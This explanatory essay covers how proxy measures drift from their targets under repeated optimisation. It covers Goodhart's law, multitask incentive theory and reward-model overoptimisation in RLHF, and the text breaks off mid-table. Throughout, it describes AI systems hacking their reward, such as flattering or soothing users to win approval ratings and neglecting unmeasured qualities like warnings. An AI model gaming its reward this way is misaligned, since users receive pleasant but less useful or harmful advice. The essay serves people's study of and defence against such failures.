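# How proxy measures drift from their targets under repeated optimisation, and how to detect delayed harms

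## What a proxy is, and why repetition and delay matter

A proxy measure is a quantity that people reward or select on in place of an outcome they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare, and companies that train AI systems use numerical scores as a proxy for good answers. People usually pick a proxy because it rises with the outcome. But once people or training algorithms push the proxy up hard, it can keep improving while the outcome stalls or gets worse.

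Suppose the makers of an AI assistant retrain it every month on its users' approval ratings. They want users to be better off some months later, for example with a correct tax return or a lease that has no hidden traps. That later benefit is the target. The approval rating, which a user gives in a second at the end of a chat, is the proxy. Each monthly cycle of collecting ratings, training and releasing is a round, and each round starts from the model that the last one produced. Suppose the makers also phone a random sample of users after three months to ask how things turned out, and never train on the answers or use them to choose between versions. The calls are then an audit measure, which is a separate measurement of the target that the system is not optimised to raise, though it is imperfect like any survey.

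*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A ten-point rise in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that hearts cause users to return, or that users who return are better off. Han and colleagues state that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

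### Two laws and four mechanisms

The best-known warning about proxies came out of monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that he and his colleagues found a stable relationship between incomes, interest rates and the public's demand for money. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply. It dropped the limits in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, though it held for narrow money. Goodhart's explanation is that banks, now free to compete, bid up deposit rates so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

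He saw the same pattern abroad, nearly always in whichever measure the central bank had picked, and made a joke of it in a footnote for a 1975 conference. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, give the wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is stronger, because it drops "tend to". (It also uses "target" for the thing that people pursue, which in the terms above is the proxy.)

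Goodhart's footnote concerns a number that stops being informative. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that what the number measures may itself get worse. The more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social processes it should monitor. One of Campbell's illustrations was a school programme in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test.

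Neither law explains how the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which look like this in the assistant's case:

- Regressional: a proxy is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest score also chooses favourable error. The version with the best ratings in June probably owes part of its lead to luck, such as a run of easy questions.
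- Extremal: optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Friendly replies may have gone with useful ones across the range that users had seen, and the link may fail for replies far friendlier than any of those.
- Causal: the makers intervene on something that raises the proxy without passing through the target. If they show the rating button only after chats that ended well, approval rises and no user is better off.
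- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. Sellers could give approving ratings to every reply that recommends their products.

The mechanisms often occur together, but some are more worrying than others. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the regressional case, where the error is bell-shaped noise, a higher score still means a better outcome on average, but the improvement is smaller than one would expect from the score. Every inexact measure has this shortfall. With the other mechanisms, optimising beyond a moderate level can make the outcome worse.

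### How training puts pressure on a proxy

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text piece by piece according to probabilities it has learned. People cannot score every reply the model produces during training, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers build a reward model to score replies in their place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the language model is adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last step is the reinforcement learning, and it creates the optimisation pressure.

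The reward model is usually a language model too, altered so that it outputs a single number. In the common version people compare two replies, A and B, and developers fit the scores r so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points to 88%. Where users rate single replies, as with the hearts at Meta, the reward model can instead predict the chance of a good rating. Either way, the model reduces a great deal of information to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how AI systems exploit their scores, treat this as compression, in which very different replies, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score.

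A language model that chases the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before this stage. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, with π(y) the trained model's probability of giving reply y and π₀(y) the reference model's, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

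$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible replies half the time. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If the trained model gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, and if it always gives that one, about 0.69 nats. Divergence measures how far behaviour has moved but not in which direction, so an assistant that has moved towards better advice can have the same divergence as one that has moved towards flattery.

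The penalty is common but not universal. *DAPO* (2025) presents a system for training models on long chains of reasoning. The system omits the penalty because such training moves the model far from its starting point anyway, and it rewards correct final answers using a fixed rule instead of a reward model.

Repetition weakens the KL penalty. Developers often alternate between reward learning and training, and according to *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) they reset the reference to the starting model of each round. The penalty then limits how far the assistant moves in one round, but not how far it moves in total. After twelve monthly rounds, the assistant can be far from the original model even if no month showed an alarming KL value. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the extra rounds as a way to improve both the replies and the proxy reward function with fresh human feedback, while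 Wang and colleagues warn that the two models can develop the same blind spots.

### What one round of checking can miss

Suppose the makers test June's version carefully, users like it, and nothing looks wrong. The makers could still miss a gap between the proxy and the target that widens with further optimisation, a harm that appears later, or a harm that builds up from small effects.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the widening gap with a small model, which fits the assistant if we relabel its variables. Here x is how pleasant a reply is to read, y is how well it deals with the user's problem, and the target is x + y. Neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Ratings respond only to x, which creates a mismatch between what raises the proxy and what raises the target, called the proxy's distortion. Economists' multitask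 models of incentives deal with the same neglect of unrewarded work.

Now suppose x and y both start at 2, so the target is 4. There is slack, so x can rise to 4 while y stays at 2, and the target rises to 6. After that, every increase in x reduces y. Pushing x to its maximum of about 4.25 reduces y to zero, and the target falls to 4.25. The last 0.25 increase in the proxy lowers the target by 1.75, yet comparing only the start and finish would show a slight improvement. Going past the peak is called overoptimisation, and experiments with reward models have produced the same rise and fall.

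Meta's experiment is a real example of a growing gap. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In live tests, the version with the moderate weight drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with the heavy weight drew 28% more. The helpfulness score fell slightly at the moderate weight and further at the heavy one. The heavy weight also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The study compared three weights, not three successive rounds of optimisation, and the helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the study did not measure the target itself. Still, testing only the moderate version would have given little warning of what a heavier weight would do.

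A delayed harm becomes observable only some time after the action that caused it. The British credit reform is a plausible example. The Bank lifted its limits in 1971, lending and property prices surged in 1972 and 1973, and the bubble burst towards the end of 1973, with a crisis among smaller "fringe" banks. Anyone judging the reform in its first year would have seen the boom but not the crisis. The delay is clearer than the reform's role in the crisis, because Goodhart, looking back, thinks policy as a whole was far too weak. Similarly, a user with a worrying symptom might get a soothing reply from the assistant, rate it highly, and learn months later that waiting had harmed them.

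A cumulative harm consists of many effects, each too small to notice alone. Manheim and Garrabrant make a related point about wind power: one windmill barely affects the wind, but a planner who picks sites with a model of wind speed can put so many in one area that they change the wind and invalidate the model. Some invented figures show how the assistant's makers could miss a cumulative harm. Suppose each monthly release lowers users' well-being by 0.005 standard deviations. A trial with 10,000 users on the new version and 10,000 on the old has a standard error of about 0.014, so no single trial can distinguish the loss from noise. If the losses add up, two years of releases lower well-being by 0.12 standard deviations. A trial of the same size comparing the newest version with the two-year-old one would show a difference of more than eight standard errors.

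Delay and accumulation are separate problems, though one harm can involve both. A delayed harm can come entirely from a single bad reply whose effects appear only later. The parts of a cumulative harm may all be present on the day of release, but each is too small to detect. Waiting longer doesn't help if a trial is too small, and a huge trial that ends after a week will miss damage that takes three months to appear.

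### When a proxy holds up

The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, summarises a paper that finds the same pressure pushing proxies away from their goals in economics, neuroscience and ecology. On that account, the pressure arises whenever somebody selects or rewards based on the proxy and there are many ways to raise the proxy that are at least partly independent of the goal. The newsletter gives the example of a firm that paid typists by the keystroke, which apparently led some to spend their lunch breaks pressing one key over and over.

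However, a pull towards failure does not always lead to failure. In Neth's example, the target is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y alone. Putting everything into y and neglecting x maximises both the proxy and the target, because each unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much to the target. Hennessy and Goodhart show that even deliberate gaming need not ruin a prediction. In one version of their model, people can shift an input by an amount a at a cost of ca²/2, and the prediction formula gives that input a weight of b. Each person then shifts the input by b/c, which inflates the prediction by b²/c. A statistician can subtract exactly that amount, but must know c to do so, and people still waste effort on gaming that gains them nothing.

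Across ten chatbot versions not trained directly on heart reactions, the average score from Meta's reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in live heart reactions. When the team did train on the score, live reactions rose in the order it predicted. The score therefore still predicted heart reactions under at least this much optimisation, but the fall in the helpfulness score is a reason to doubt that heart reactions still tracked users' lasting benefit.

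Some proxies keep tracking their targets under optimisation and others do not, so the people responsible need to know when a given proxy will fail, how far they can optimise it before then, and how to detect the failure. Before and during optimisation, they have to estimate the measure's distortion, decide how hard to optimise it and when to update it, and check whether the system is changing the people or things it measures. They then have to test whether the proxy still tracks the target, find early indicators and fair comparisons for late effects, follow users over time, set a threshold for raising an alarm, and decide whether to continue, weaken or reverse the optimisation.

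## Estimating a measure's distortion before it is rewarded

The assistant's makers can estimate part of the distortion in approval ratings before they train on any. They need to list the qualities they value in a reply and estimate how strongly the ratings respond to each. The theory comes from economists who study employment contracts. A principal, such as an employer, wants some outcome, and an agent, such as a worker, decides how to spend the effort that produces it. The principal cannot see the effort and has to base pay on some measure of it.

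### How a reward on one task takes effort from another

Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task. A stronger reward then simply bought more work, and its main drawback was that it tied the agent's income to luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks at once. The agent chooses efforts a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one number per task, at a personal cost C(a), and these bring the principal a benefit B(a). The principal may be unable to observe that benefit, and pays instead on signals x = μ(a) + ε, where μ(a) is the part that effort determines and ε is random noise with covariance matrix Σ. Pay is linear, a fixed sum plus b·x, so b lists the reward per unit of each signal. If r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, the joint surplus of the two parties is

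$$B(a) - C(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, b^{\top}\Sigma\, b$$

The last term is the compensation an agent needs for an uncertain income. The fixed sum cancels out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal picks b to maximise the surplus, knowing that the agent will choose the efforts that maximise pay minus personal cost.

Take a teacher who divides effort between basic skills (a₁), which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking (a₂), which nothing measures. The teacher does some of both without any bonus. Now the school attaches a reward b to test scores. The teacher puts more into a₁, and if both kinds of teaching draw on the same hours and energy, a₂ becomes more costly at the margin and the teacher cuts it. Write C₁₂ for the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ for how fast each task's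 own marginal cost rises. Each extra unit of a₁ then displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of a₂, and the best reward is

$$b = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task and σ² is the variance of the test's noise. The numerator is the value of the extra basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills they displace. The denominator shrinks the reward when the test is noisy. Suppose each unit of a₁ displaces half a unit of a₂. If both tasks are worth 1 per unit, the numerator is 0.5, so even a perfectly accurate test deserves only half the reward that basic skills would earn on their own. If thinking skills are worth 2, the best reward is zero. If they are worth 3, the formula recommends a penalty on good scores. But a teacher who can lower scores at no personal cost would simply do so, and Holmstrom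 and Milgrom point out that zero can then be the best available reward.

The effect of rewarding test scores depends heavily on the sign of C₁₂. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative, and the reward encourages both.

### When the best reward is exactly zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time (a₁) but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice (a₂). The contractor's cost depends only on total time, a₁ + a₂, and is lowest at some positive amount T, because people like doing some work. Without any attention to the unmeasured side the job is worthless, so B(a₁, 0) = 0. Now compare the possible rewards for finishing on time:

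- With b = 0, the contractor works for T hours and doesn't mind how to divide them. The homeowner can ask for the best split and gets a job of positive value at the lowest possible cost to the contractor.
- With b > 0, moving an hour from care to speed costs the contractor nothing and raises the pay. Every hour moves, a₂ falls to zero, and the job is worthless.
- With b < 0, every hour moves away from speed. The homeowner could have asked for that split under a fixed wage, and had better ones available.

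So the best contract pays a fixed wage, however accurately the homeowner can measure completion dates and even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

A real contractor would not abandon all care for a bonus of one dollar. The sudden collapse in care comes from the assumption that an hour of work is equally burdensome on either task. If the tasks were only partial substitutes, a small reward would displace a little care, as in the teacher's case. The result also depends on care being essential, not just useful, and on the agent working without a bonus and following instructions when indifferent. If the agent did nothing for a fixed wage, a zero reward would be pointless. Finally, the result requires one person to do both tasks. With two workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving one the easily measured tasks, with stronger rewards, and the other the rest.

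How much a reward distorts an agent's behaviour also depends on the agent's own preferences. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards the poorly measured dimensions of their work. The firm can then attach strong rewards to the well-measured dimensions and rely on the managers' preferences to keep them from neglecting the others. A strong reward on a partial measure is therefore not always a mistake, but the principal has to know what the agent would do without it.

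### A test in five factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction on 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who did simple packing and assembly work on clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded each worker's output. They inspected at most 5% of the products and did not record who had made them, so workers had little reason to fear that anyone would trace a defect to them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked all the output and counted each worker's defects.

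The nine sessions typically lasted three days. After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a bonus for every unit above an hourly threshold that was, on average, 24% higher than baseline output. The other half received only a letter of encouragement. The groups then swapped. Across 2,272 hourly observations, the bonus raised output by 16.2% relative to the letter and the defect rate by 72.4%.

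The defect figure needs some care because it comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the observations had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every observation before taking logs. They report that the size of this number makes little difference. But the raw average defect rates are 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of about a third that is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Output net of defects still went up. If each unit had one possible defect, these averages imply that a defect would have to cost about 25 times the value of a unit to cancel the extra output. That is plausible if the defect makes an alarm fail during a burglary, but not if it is only a crooked label.

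Nearly all of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7% more, with no significant change in defects. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant trade-off only for the flat-wage group. The researchers tentatively suggest that the piece-rate workers were already near their limits. If so, adding pressure to a system already optimised for a proxy may reveal little new damage, because most of the damage occurred in earlier rounds. Comparing the system with a version from before the optimisation would be more informative.

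Hong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier field evidence is mixed. Experiments that paid teachers for results in Kenya and India raised the rewarded scores without harming unrewarded ones. A previous experiment in one of the same Chinese factories also found no trade-off on tasks where managers could see the quality. Even in the 126-worker experiment, the letter alone raised output by about 9% without a significant rise in defects. Displacement seems most likely where the reward is strong and nobody monitors the unrewarded aspects of the work.

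### Distortion as an angle

Cost functions like the teacher's are hard to estimate. The economist George Baker developed a simpler model that reduces a proxy's defects to two numbers. In the notation of *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006), the vector a lists the amount of each kind of effort, f lists how much a unit of each adds to the target, and g lists how much it adds to the proxy. The target is f·a (the sum of the products of matching entries), the proxy is g·a plus noise of variance σ², and effort costs |a|²/2, where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts.

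An agent who earns b per unit of proxy maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2. The derivative with respect to each effort is bgᵢ − aᵢ, so the agent sets a = bg. In other words, effort goes in the proxy's direction, whatever f is. The surplus then becomes

$$S(b) = b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 r\sigma^2$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best reward:

$$b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

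Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the surplus at this best reward into three factors:

$$S(b^*) = \frac{|f|^2}{2}\;\times\;\cos^2\theta\;\times\;\frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2/|g|^2}$$

The factor |f|²/2 is the surplus the principal would get by directing every effort. The angle θ between f and g measures distortion, with cos θ = f·g/(|f||g|). θ is zero when the proxy weights every effort in the same proportions as the target. The last factor accounts for the loss from noise.

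Suppose the assistant can put effort into pleasantness and usefulness, with f = (1, 3) and g = (3, 1), so users benefit mostly from usefulness but ratings respond mostly to pleasantness. Then f·g = 6, both vectors have squared length 10, and cos θ = 0.6. Without noise, the best reward is 0.6 and the surplus is 1.8, compared with 5 if g pointed in the same direction as f. If noise is large enough that rσ² = 10, the best reward drops to 0.3 and the surplus to 0.9. The makers can reduce the noise by averaging more ratings, which raises the surplus back towards 1.8. More ratings can't raise it beyond 1.8, because the remaining loss comes from what the ratings respond to.

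As long as f·g is positive, a stronger reward always raises the target in this model, but past the best reward the extra effort costs more than the target gains, so the surplus falls. In the noiseless example, the target is 6b and the cost of effort is 5b². At b = 1.2 the target is 7.2, double its value of 3.6 at the best reward, but effort also costs 7.2, so the surplus is zero. At b = 1.5 the target is 9 and the cost is 11.25. If f·g is negative, every increase in the reward lowers the target.

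A proxy can correlate perfectly with its target in data from before the reward even when f·g is negative, so the correlation people often cite in a proxy's defence does not show that rewarding it will help the target. Suppose that extra pleasantness harms users because it reassures them when they should worry, so that f = (−2, 3), while g is still (3, 1). Suppose also that replies so far have differed only in overall care, which raises pleasantness and usefulness equally, so a = (s, s). Then the target is s and the proxy is 4s, and the two correlate perfectly. Once training rewards the proxy, a = b(3, 1), which makes the proxy 10b and the target −3b. The old data contained no replies that were pleasant without being useful, so we could not have used them to estimate the value of such replies.

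Kaarbøe and Olsen recount Baker's example of a school system whose test scores are informative until it uses them to motivate teachers. They add that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, if good scores lead to later pay rises or better classes. In the same way, ratings may already shape an assistant if its makers have always released the best-rated version, even if they have never trained on the ratings. Comparing the correlation between the measure and its target before and after the reward begins would expose the problem, but only once the reward is in place.

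Budde shows that using the angle to measure distortion means assuming that tasks don't affect one another's cost and that a unit of effort costs the same on each. In one example, only task 1 matters to the principal but the proxy counts both tasks equally, so cos²θ is 0.5. If effort on each task lowers the cost of effort on the other (the cost is a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂²), the principal would want some of task 2 anyway, and a principal facing a risk-neutral agent gets 75% of the best possible surplus instead of 50%. The angle between the two lists of weights is therefore only a guide to what matters, which is how far the resulting behaviour departs from the ideal.

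### When the target itself falls

An agent in Baker's model can respond to a bigger reward by working harder on everything the proxy detects. If the agent has a fixed budget of effort, however, it must do less of one thing to do more of another. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems with such a budget.

In a simple case of their model, a reply has two equally valuable qualities, and the evaluation measures only the first. Efforts e₁ and e₂ go into the measured and unmeasured quality, with e₁ + e₂ = 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The system behaves as if it were maximising √e₁ + (1 − λ)√e₂, where λ is the degree to which behaviour follows the evaluation signal instead of the target. At the optimum, a small amount of extra effort would increase this sum equally whichever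 quality it went into, so √e₂ = (1 − λ)√e₁. Since total effort is 1, measured quality is 1/√(1 + (1 − λ)²).

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Measured quality | Unmeasured quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 1.095 |

The proxy improves throughout, while the target falls at an increasing rate. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, total value falls by about 0.4 points for each point gained in measured quality. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it falls by about 2.5 points, because the measured quality has little room left to improve and the unmeasured quality loses its most productive effort.

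Here the target falls from the start only because the system begins with the ideal split. Training can also increase total effort. If total effort doubles while λ rises from 0 to 0.9, total value rises from 1.414 to about 1.55, even though the unmeasured quality falls from 0.707 to 0.141. The target can therefore rise while one of its parts is severely neglected, and the makers would miss this if their audit measure gave only an overall figure.

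### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) conclude in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare a reward function to an employment contract, which almost never covers every situation. People can't foresee all contingencies, drafting terms for those they do foresee is costly, and some terms are useless because no court could verify them. Designers of AI rewards similarly face side effects they didn't think of, engineering costs, and qualities that no known method can turn into a training signal. Sometimes they also leave a reward incomplete on purpose, expecting to revise it when they know more.

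Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson applies to self-driving cars. Designers can fairly easily reward a car for finishing a trip quickly without speeding or crashing, but they can't easily reward the small courtesies that keep traffic flowing. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall, and in some cases designers should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract mentions only carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, expecting blame, a bill or a guilty conscience for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Current language models start with more background than that robot because they have learned a good deal about such unstated expectations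 from human text. In Wang and Huang's notation, this background belongs to the 1 − λ part, and heavy training on a partial reward can weaken its influence.

### An index of neglect

Wang and Huang turn the theory into a number for each quality. They start from five axioms:

- The output has at least two dimensions of quality.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- Behaviour responds to the evaluation.
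- Resources are finite.
- Each tool that a system can use adds at least one dimension, and a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add one more, such as whether the system correctly feeds the output of a search into a calculator.

They also assume that behaviour looks like the maximisation of a weighted sum, as in the table above, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. If wᵢ is the value of dimension i and mᵢ is the weight it gets from the evaluation, the distortion index is

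$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{m_i}{w_i} + (1 - \lambda)$$

with mᵢ = 0 for a dimension that the evaluation doesn't cover. Uncovered dimensions then have the lowest index, 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that they never get more effort than they would in the ideal allocation, and that total value is always lower than it could be. The proof uses the first four axioms and the assumption about behaviour. It says nothing about the size of the loss, which may be trivial when λ is small.

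It is safer to use the index to rank dimensions than to judge whether each one gets too much or too little effort. Wang and Huang read an index above 1 as too much effort and below 1 as too little, but that cut-off doesn't hold in their own model. In the fixed-budget example, the measured quality has an index of exactly 1, yet its effort has nearly doubled at λ = 0.9. The dividing line lies somewhere between the lowest and highest index on the list. Ranking is also easier, because λ is the same for every dimension and the order depends only on mᵢ/wᵢ.

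Their boldest claim is about AI agents that use many tools. With T tools and a fraction α of pairs that interact, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality. Suppose α is 0.1 and the makers can evaluate only one dimension per tool. They cover 69% of the dimensions with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. As tools are added, coverage shrinks towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools and each dimension uses at least some fixed amount of that budget. The result depends heavily on this second condition, but a single test of whether the final answer is right can catch errors from many pairs of tools at once. The coverage figure also counts minor dimensions as much as important ones.

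Wang and Huang's further conclusion that the damage grows without bound as coverage shrinks does not follow from their model. With equal weights, square-root returns and λ = 0.9, the system achieves 77% of the best possible value when half of the dimensions are uncovered, 58% when nine-tenths are, and 77% again when 99% are. It approaches 100% as coverage vanishes, because diminishing returns limit how much effort the few rewarded dimensions can absorb. The loss could keep growing if λ or the reward weights rose at the same time. Adding tools without adding tests is therefore a reason to look for neglected qualities, but the coverage ratio cannot be used to predict how much harm the neglect will cause.

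They also respond to the suggestion that one reward model could judge a whole sequence of actions, saying that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But in Baker's model, a single number is a perfect proxy if g points in the same direction as f. A score that responded to every quality in the right proportions would cause no distortion, although such a score is hard to build. The distortion depends on which qualities move the score, and the makers can test this.

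### Do AI systems have anything to economise on?

One objection is that this theory is about people. A language model doesn't worry about an unstable income or get tired, so r and C(a) seem to have no meaning for it.

Risk aversion turns out to matter little. The fixed-wage result holds for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, and with r = 0 Baker's formula loses its noise term but keeps cos²θ. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews six models of incentives that all leave risk aversion out, including models of "get what you pay for" problems. (Noise still hurts in AI training, but through the selection of lucky errors.)

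Limited resources can substitute for effort cost. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) treats language models as agents with a budget of computation for answering and limits on which combinations of qualities they can produce. Some models, for example, may be unable to avoid fabrications without getting worse at something else. Under the paper's assumptions, a bigger budget scales up the output but doesn't change which mixtures of qualities a designer can obtain, so more computation alone would not fix a distorted reward. The paper's experiments combine the outputs of several models, so they don't measure how strongly qualities compete in practice.

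Training imposes limits as well. A model has finite capacity, and a batch of human comparisons carries little information about a quality on which few of the pairs differ. The KL penalty also acts much like an effort cost. For small changes in a model, the divergence is approximately quadratic. In suitable units, training then maximises g·a − β|a|²/2, which gives a = g/β, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as strengthening the reward. Unlike a worker's effort, however, the KL penalty is not a burden on anyone. The model's makers care about f·a itself and much less about f·a minus the penalty, so the cases to worry about are those in which the target falls.

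The objection is stronger where qualities don't compete. Longer reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, in which case a reward for accuracy helps coherence too. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured qualities can benefit, but say this only reduces the distortion unless the overlap is complete. Their paper is theoretical, though they propose experiments that would vary budgets, tools and reward weights and track the unrewarded qualities. Until somebody has done this for a given system, the index's ranking is an untested prediction.

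### Ranking what the measure will neglect

Wang and Huang end with an assessment procedure, which the assistant's makers could adapt as follows.

1. List the qualities that make a reply good for the user, drawing on experts, complaints and interviews. Include qualities that nobody knows how to measure.
2. Estimate the value wᵢ of a one-step improvement in each, for instance by asking experts which of two improvements they would rather have. It's best to do this before anyone looks at the scores.
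3. Estimate the reward mᵢ on each quality. With access to the inside of the reward model, the makers can calculate how the score changes with each quality. Otherwise they can write pairs of replies that differ in one respect only, such as the same advice on a lease with and without a warning about a hidden trap, and average the difference in score. If they show the same pairs to human raters, they can also learn whether a distortion comes from the raters or from the reward model.
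4. Rank the qualities by mᵢ/wᵢ. The units of the score don't matter, since a change of units multiplies every ratio by the same number.
5. For those near the bottom, check whether they compete with the highly rewarded ones for length, computation or capacity.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Quality | Value w | Effect on score m | m/w | Index at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
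| Pleasant tone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Correct facts | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Warning of hidden traps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Brevity | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Brevity ends up below the unmeasured quality because it lowers the score. Wang and Huang's proof excludes this case by assuming that every covered quality earns a positive reward, but the case is realistic because evaluation scores often rise with length. Warnings about traps may still be the bigger concern, because they are worth three times as much to the user. The makers would want to ask about both in their three-month calls.

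The estimates apply to the replies that the makers tested. Training will move the assistant towards replies with unusually high scores, where each quality may have a different effect, so it makes sense to repeat the paired comparisons on the highest-scoring replies the assistant can already generate. The makers also cannot rank a quality that is missing from their list. Asking users an open question in the calls, such as what they wish the assistant had mentioned, is an easy way to find missing qualities.

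## Deciding how hard to optimise a fixed measure

Developers who know which qualities a measure neglects must still decide how hard to optimise it. Suppose the assistant's makers have trained a reward model on users' ratings and won't change it during this round. They could optimise lightly, by generating a few replies to each question and sending the one with the highest score, or heavily, by training the assistant against the score for thousands of steps. The best amount of optimisation depends mostly on the kind of error among the highest scores.

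### Why plain noise disappoints but does no harm

Write V for a reply's value to the user, X for the reward model's error, and U = V + X for the score. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected value of a reply with score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mu_V + (u - \mu_V - \mu_X)\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

where μ stands for a mean and σ² for a variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula and show that it holds approximately for any small, bounded error. If value and error vary equally, a reply that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. The fraction at the end equals the squared correlation between proxy and target, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 delivers 81% of the improvement it promises, and one with a correlation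 of 0.5 delivers 25%.

The target rises by only a fraction of any increase in the score, but that fraction is positive and the same at every score, so the target never declines. Bell curves fall off so steeply that a moderately good reply with a moderate error is far more common than a mediocre reply with a huge one. If V and X both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from a value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a value of 0 and an error of 6. If all errors were like this, the makers could optimise as hard as their computing budget allowed.

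### How the tails decide the outcome

Now suppose that large errors are more common, so that their frequency falls only with the fourth power of their size. Very high scores are then evidence of error. A score of 6 is nearly six times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 6 as from a value of 3 and an error of 3. A score of 12 is about four million times as likely to come from a value of 0 and an error of 12 as from a value of 6 and an error of 6.

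El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens when somebody keeps only the top fraction of options by a proxy and makes that fraction ever smaller. They name four regimes:

| Target | Error | As selection gets stricter | Name |
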